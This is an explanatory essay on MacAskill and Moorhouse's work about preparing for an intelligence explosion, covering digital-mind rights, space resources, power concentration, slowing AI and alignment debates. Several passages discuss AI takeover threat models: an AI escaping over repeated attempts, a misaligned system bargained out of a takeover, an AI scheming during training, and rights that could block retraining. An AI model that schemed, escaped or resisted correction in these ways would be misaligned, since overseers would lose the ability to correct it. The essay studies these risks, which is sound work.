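A digital mind is an AI system that may have experiences or interests that matter morally. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness in animals, let alone in machines, so companies will probably build vast numbers of AI systems without anyone knowing whether they can suffer. Even with a reliable test, it would be unclear what death means for a being that its owner can restore from a saved copy, or whether a thousand nearly identical copies have a thousand times the interests of one.

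Commercial pressure makes it harder to tell whether AI has feelings. Customers want companions, romantic partners and convincing imitations of dead relatives, so companies will build AI that acts as if it has feelings whether or not it does. Companies also have a reason to train AI to deny being sentient or to say that it enjoys serving people, because moral claims would interfere with business. An AI's reports about its own feelings may therefore depend mostly on which product its maker sells. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the possible result to factory-farmed chickens, which breeders have selected to grow about four times as fast as in the 1950s.

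Human rules for political rights can fit digital minds badly. If digital minds matter morally, it seems that somebody should represent their interests, but "one AI instance, one vote" would give power to whichever AI copied itself fastest. If one system copied itself every day and every copy did the same, there would be more than 8 billion of them after 33 days, enough to outvote humanity, provided the owner had enough computers. In practice, the owner might control all those votes.

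MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore concentrate on rights that protect an AI from interference, namely the rights to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm it. They also consider a right to leave certain conditions permanently, which would prevent an owner from reloading a copy that had objected. The design rules they consider would require that a sentient AI can express its interests accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons and indicate that it wants to leave its situation. Another possible rule would ban simulating living people without their consent. They think the most important work for now is research into which rights would be desirable, and they are not calling for as many rights as possible.

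One objection is that legal standing for AI could obscure human responsibility. This objection is strongest against letting AIs own property and sign contracts, because a developer could then more easily claim that the AI alone is to blame when something goes wrong. It has less force against basic welfare rules. Animal cruelty laws protect animals without making them legal persons, and a ban on reloading an AI that had objected could work the same way.

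### Claims on space

The argument about space starts from the history of empires. Russia was a modest regional state in the mid-1500s, but by 1900 it had expanded its territory fiftyfold, partly because of better military technology. Modern Russia still benefits from that land. In space a temporary lead could be worth much more, because Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output and asteroids contain large amounts of materials that are scarce here. A country or company that got there first could dominate the others without attacking them or even making them poorer. Latecomers would also have to lift everything out of Earth's gravity, while the leader could build with materials already in space.

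MacAskill and Moorhouse extend the argument to other stars. They calculate that less than a minute of the Sun's output could accelerate 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99 per cent of the speed of light. Such probes could reach the ten nearest star systems in about a decade. If a settled star system is easy to defend, whoever arrives first could keep it indefinitely.

This part of the case is much more speculative. The calculation gives the minimum energy to launch the probes, but leaves out the equipment needed to collect that energy and to slow the probes on arrival. The paper suggests that distance and clouds of dust would protect a settled system from attackers, but acknowledges that its authors know of no standard discussion of the question. The argument about the Solar System doesn't depend on any of this, so the case for early rules on asteroids and solar power is considerably stronger.

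Their proposals for the Solar System range from informal norms, through UN approval for each claim, to an outright ban on owning or using space resources. A rule could also take effect only after an agreed trigger, such as the start of an intelligence explosion or the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. For missions beyond the Solar System, they suggest requiring a high degree of international consensus. Governments might accept that fairly easily now, because hardly any have plans it would obstruct.

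In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new space agreements by around 2027, the year planned for the UN space conference UNISPACE IV. The last significant agreement, the Outer Space Treaty, had been effectively unchanged for almost 60 years. The *2025 UN Conference on Space Law and Policy* (2025), from the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, lists a two-day meeting on space law in Vienna in November 2025. The office also runs a separate consultation on activities on the Moon. Governments can discuss rules at these meetings but are not bound to any. MacAskill discussed the urgency of the subject again in another podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *We're Not Ready for AGI*. Decisions about asteroid mining are likely to come first, and they could set the precedent for much larger claims.

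### When one remedy worsens another problem

Some people want to combine AGI development into a single project. When several developers compete, each has a reason to neglect safety, because any that stops to run more tests falls behind. A single project would ease that pressure, but the people in charge of it would control the most capable AI in the world, with no rival able to resist them. Governments also couldn't follow Davidson and colleagues' advice to buy from several independent suppliers, since only one would exist.

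An international project might divide that control. Hadshar discussed the idea in a January 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast, including voting rules for a US-led coalition and the chance that the first developer of AGI becomes a de facto world government. Voting rules help only while the project's leaders have to obey them, so the votes would count for little if the project's AI systems would follow those leaders against the member governments.

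Giving AI rights creates a similar conflict with alignment. An AI that can own property and pursue its aims openly has less reason to deceive people or seize power. But the same rights would give it more resources if it did turn against people, and might rule out some methods researchers use to make AI safe. Researchers may need to retrain a model against its stated wishes, or to test the same copy repeatedly, which a right not to be reloaded could forbid. A rule that an AI must be able to express its interests accurately would interfere much less with alignment and might even help, because researchers could more easily correct a system that told them what it wanted.

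## What can be left to aligned superintelligence, and what to do now

Many people who expect superintelligence think that alignment is the only thing worth working on now and that nearly all of these other problems can wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this the "all or nothing" view. Its proponents argue that a misaligned superintelligence will take over, so any treaties on asteroids or laws on digital minds will have been wasted effort. An aligned one will be far better than people at drafting treaties and laws, so people should leave that work to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse call leaving a problem for aligned superintelligence "punting", or deferral.

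The argument depends mostly on its claim about aligned superintelligence, because the risk of takeover only reduces the expected value of other preparation. If that risk is 10 per cent, a law that matters only when people stay in control still has 90 per cent of the expected value it would have without the risk. Early work would be worthless only if aligned superintelligence would solve the remaining problems just as well without it.

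Some work can be left to aligned superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of drug discovery. If AI will soon find drug candidates much faster, people who search by hand today will make a difference only until that AI arrives. They would also mostly defer work on nanotechnology and on technology for reshaping human preferences, since both will probably come late in the technology explosion. They would still want a few experts on each, because these technologies could affect other challenges. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that deferral is right in many cases, "but not in all".

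### Problems that can't wait

A coup could happen before superintelligence exists to prevent it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI of intermediate ability might be enough for a group to seize a country or an AI company. They expect this danger to come before the danger of AI takeover, because AI systems can seize power more easily when they are helping people who already have some. Superintelligence could not easily undo a coup afterwards, because an aligned superintelligence controlled by a dictator would protect the dictator.

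Other opportunities to act pass before the problem arises. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these could affect how large drone armies later become. The chance to influence these norms is a weaker reason to hurry than the danger of a coup, since a government with an overwhelming lead could ignore a norm it had accepted when it was weaker.

People also take years to train and replace. Leaders who stay in charge after superintelligence arrives will rely partly on what they already know and may not have time to catch up. Political terms and chief executives' tenures usually last years, and finding a successor can take months or more. If the fastest part of the intelligence explosion lasts two years, many of the people who govern it will already be in office when it starts.

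Early work can also affect how soon superintelligence helps with a problem and who has access to it. Researchers can collect data and define questions for a particular problem so that AI becomes useful on it sooner. Even a few months could matter, because AI research effort could more than double in that time. Superintelligent advice might go only to the heads of a few companies, to one government, or to anybody who downloads an open model. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour wide access because a small group with sole access would be hard to hold to account, but they would restrict dangerous knowledge, such as how to design biological weapons.

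### A bargain while nobody knows who will win

Some agreements are possible only while the outcome is uncertain. The United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it reached superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country would rather have a guaranteed 20 per cent of power and resources than a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything. Once one side had won, it would no longer have an incentive to share.

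Both options give the same expected share, 20 per cent. The guarantee is better only for a party with diminishing returns, for whom each extra bit of power is worth less than the one before. A simple way to represent this is to value a share *x* at √*x*:

- A sure 20 per cent is worth √0.2, or about 0.45.
- A 20 per cent chance of everything is worth 0.2 × √1, or 0.20.

A stronger rival with an 80 per cent chance of winning also gains from a deal, though less. A guaranteed 80 per cent share is worth about 0.89 to it, compared with 0.80 for taking its chances.

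The advantage disappears if a party's preferences are linear, meaning that twice as much power is twice as good. Both options are then worth 0.20, so the party has no reason to sign. A government that mainly wants security and prosperity probably has steeply diminishing returns to power, but a leader who wants the whole world to follow one ideology may not.

Rivals may also be too confident of winning to reach a deal. With square-root preferences, a party that thinks it has a chance *p* of winning will accept any guaranteed share above *p*². Two rivals who each expect a 60 per cent chance would settle for just over 36 per cent each, so they can still agree. If each expects an 80 per cent chance, each wants at least 64 per cent, and no split satisfies both. With linear preferences, a deal fails whenever their estimates add up to more than 100 per cent.

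The hardest problem is enforcement. Suppose the weaker party agrees to stop racing in return for a promised 20 per cent share. In the square-root example, this makes sense only if the promise has at least a 45 per cent chance of being kept. By the time it is due, the winner may be too strong for anyone to punish for breaking it. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that credible commitments are very hard to make, but suggest that AI could help, for example by verifiably making each side's automated forces obey a treaty. But AI that can do this may not arrive until it is clear who will win.

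### Measures that help with many problems

MacAskill and Moorhouse particularly emphasize improving decision-making in general, because this would help even with challenges that nobody has foreseen. They want developers to build AI tools that check arguments in real time, forecast events, tutor politicians and advise on policy, and to design these tools so that they improve as AI models do.

They also want better model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave. These should settle in advance what an AI will do in rare but important situations. For example, a developer might instruct an AI to obey both the US Constitution and the president, who then gives an order that may be unconstitutional. The specification should set how confident the AI must be that the order is unconstitutional before it refuses. It could also require the AI to refuse to help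 with an extreme power grab even if the request is legal. If outsiders could verify that a model followed its specification, rival governments could better judge how threatening it was.

This gives a lot of power to whoever writes the specification. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in April 2026, MacAskill said that only a few people, even at the leading companies, have primary responsibility for an AI's character. He wants AI to help users reflect on their values but not to promote a particular moral theory. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that an AI with no goals except following instructions might be safer because it would have no reason to seek power. MacAskill called this a great argument but was unsure whether it works. An AI trained on the writing of people with goals might pick up a goal anyway, one that nobody chose. As one compromise, he suggested that companies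 use purely obedient AI internally, with every interaction logged, while the AI they release to the public has some concern for society.

In early 2025, British and American civil servants working in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful AI models available to the public. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that governments make this easier by revising their rules, signing confidentiality agreements with developers and training staff. This is one of their most convincing proposals, because it would be useful even without an intelligence explosion.

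"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" also recommends supporting more responsible leaders. Machine-learning researchers could form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that crossed certain red lines, but they would lose most of this influence once AI could do their jobs. Investors, customers, journalists and voters could pressure leaders too. Governments could pay experts more and stop rejecting skilled applicants who lack formal qualifications. But people disagree about who counts as responsible, so each group may support its own side.

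### A trigger point and Anthropic's 26 per cent

If each advance in AI looks modest, people may never agree that something serious is happening. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest agreeing beforehand on a trigger point that marks the start of the intelligence explosion, such as when AI has automated 50 per cent of machine-learning researchers' work.

In September 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell 2026) reported an estimate for August by Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude. The share was under 1 per cent in February. This increase does not necessarily mean that the world is halfway to the proposed trigger, because leading a piece of work is different from automating the labour behind it. People still supervise Claude and may do much of the work themselves. The estimate also covers only one company and relies on ratings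 by Anthropic's own models, whereas the trigger refers to machine-learning researchers in general.

A reader pointed out on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that any measure based on shares of work has a further problem because AI changes what work a company does. If Claude runs thousands of small experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, its share of the work rises even though the human researchers do as much as before.

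Measuring the speed of research avoids this problem but is harder. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) described an August company report in which Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its main software. Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research. According to a summary by Globaia, METR studied the company from the inside between August and October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. But METR would not have been surprised if the improvement had been 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Speed is closer to what worries MacAskill and Moorhouse, but with a range that wide, governments could easily disagree about whether AI had reached the trigger.

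### How to slow the explosion

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest three ways to give people more time. One is for a leading power, such as the United States with its allies, to get far enough ahead that it can slow down when progress is fastest. Rivals might accept this if the leader promised to share power and benefits, but they would have to trust the promise. Or they might try to sabotage the leader's AI.

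Regulation that makes sense for other reasons could also slow AI development. Examples include mandatory tests for alignment and dangerous capabilities before a model's release, and rules to protect the welfare of AI systems. Such regulation would probably need international agreement, since otherwise it could help countries that ignored it.

The most disputed suggestion is to start the intelligence explosion earlier so that it lasts longer and peaks at a lower speed. Suppose the efficiency of AI software can double twenty times, an increase of about a million times, before it reaches its limits. If human researchers achieve ten of those doublings before AI takes over their work, the software feedback loop has only ten left.

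Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, called this "a terrible and reckless idea" in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post about *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Nobody knows exactly when AI will start to improve itself rapidly, so trying to spread the explosion out could set it off. Moorhouse agreed that it would be reckless to accidentally bring forward a software intelligence explosion or make one more likely. The suggestion also conflicts with the rest of their case, because an earlier start would leave less time to negotiate treaties, train officials and choose leaders.

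AI developers themselves have since discussed slowing down. Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that the world would benefit if developers could slow or pause work on the most advanced AI, The Decoder reported. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. They suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, as the measure.

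In December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. An agreement to slow down therefore faces the same difficulty as the trigger point, and companies also have a reason to choose a measure they can get around.

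### The objection that alignment comes first

Colbourn's main objection is that nobody has shown that superintelligence can be aligned, even in principle. He puts the chance of takeover at about 90 per cent if somebody builds superintelligence. He thinks the other challenges will mostly never arise and wants an enforced global moratorium. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a similar view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

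Moorhouse agreed that people who think takeover is overwhelmingly likely should concentrate on preventing it, but he thinks humanity will more likely than not avoid a full takeover. He also argued that a problem can undermine everything else without deserving all the effort. His example was a traffic accident on the way to a wedding, which would ruin the wedding but doesn't justify spending the whole wedding budget on car safety. Colbourn replied that traffic accidents are unlikely, whereas a takeover is not.

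Moorhouse also compared somebody who thinks takeover has a 60 per cent chance with somebody who thinks it has a 1 per cent chance. If the work is equally tractable and neglected for both, preventing takeover is 60 times as important to the first person as to the second. Other preparation is still about 0.4 times as important to the first person, because it matters only if there is no takeover, which the first person thinks has a 40 per cent chance and the second a 99 per cent chance. For Colbourn, who puts the chance of takeover at 90 per cent, the 0.4 falls to about 0.1. Colbourn answered that even this is too high, because he thinks the only way to prevent takeover is not to build superintelligence, and that not building it would make the other preparation redundant.

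They also disagree about how reliable alignment has to be. Colbourn wants "13 9s" of safety, or a failure rate of one in ten trillion. Another commenter, Sharmake, thought 90 to 99 per cent might be enough, because an AI would probably have only hundreds or thousands of real chances to escape. That isn't enough by itself, because an AI with a 1 per cent chance of success on each of a thousand attempts would almost certainly escape. Sharmake's stronger point is that catching the AI once could let developers study it and stop further attempts, though Colbourn doubts that they would catch it.

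If Colbourn is right about the odds, preventing takeover should come first, but some of MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposals would still be useful. Colbourn himself welcomed the union of computer scientists and the idea of slowing down, and a moratorium would need well-informed governments to enforce it. He also noted that the paper never mentioned a pause or moratorium, and Moorhouse accepted that he and MacAskill perhaps should have emphasised pausing more.

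### MacAskill's later proposals

*Better Futures*, MacAskill's August 2025 essay series, argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives may matter at least as much as making survival more likely. For example, suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and, if it survives, would achieve half of what it could. Guaranteeing survival would raise the expected value from 0.4 to 0.5, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.8. This example compares the scale of the two problems but not how hard they are to solve.

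MacAskill added a pause to his proposals in January 2026 with "A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion" (listed in Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill*). A version of it, *Idea* (MacAskill, 2026), appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in February. Under this plan, the United States would commit in advance to stop frontier AI development for a month once AI reaches a threshold. A panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would decide when that has happened, so the decision would not rely on a single number such as 50 per cent.

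During that month, countries that verifiably pause their own development can send delegates to help draft treaties on AI, new weapons, space resources, digital minds and the protection of democracy. The threshold has to come late enough that the danger is obvious and AI can help with the drafting, but before any country is so far ahead that others can no longer put pressure on it.

MacAskill presented the plan as unfinished work that he did not intend to pursue further. It would be most useful if the explosion took months or a few years, which he thought most likely. If it took days or weeks, the convention could start too late, and if the leading country were only weeks ahead, a month's pause could lose it the lead. The United States might also ignore the treaties once it was powerful enough. MacAskill replied that it might keep to them anyway, or that the treaties could require any further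 AI development to be done by an international project. He thought the strongest alternative was to pass substantive regulation as soon as possible.

He also proposed bargaining with AI. In the April interview he imagined a fairly early misaligned system with a 50 per cent chance of taking over the world. If it valued money linearly and the world economy were worth a quadrillion dollars, people would have to offer it $500 trillion to give up the attempt. If the value it placed on money grew only with the square root of the amount, they would still have to offer a quarter of the economy. MacAskill therefore wants developers to train AI so that the value it places on extra money falls even more sharply than that, and it prefers a modest but certain payment to attempting a takeover.

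One method would be to train an AI to choose a sure $100 over an even chance of $210 or nothing. If it made the same choice however rich it was, Rabin's calibration theorem implies that it would also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Models already seem somewhat averse to risk after their initial training. But MacAskill acknowledged that the method could fail if an AI were scheming during training. The AI would also have to believe that people would pay. He suggested that an independent non-profit with trustees could honour the deals, like the foundations that look after people whose bodies have been frozen.

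His wider aim is what he calls viatopia, a state from which society can steer itself towards a good future without having decided yet what that future is. The summary in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (80000_Hours, 2026) compares viatopia to the US Constitutional Convention, which set up a way of making decisions instead of fixing one outcome. MacAskill wants power spread widely, partly because he thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views. He also considers a coalition of democracies safer than a US-only AGI project, since one democracy could become authoritarian but several are unlikely to do so together. Viatopia leaves the hardest moral questions for later, when people may have much better advice, but people would have to decide before superintelligence arrives who gets to answer them.
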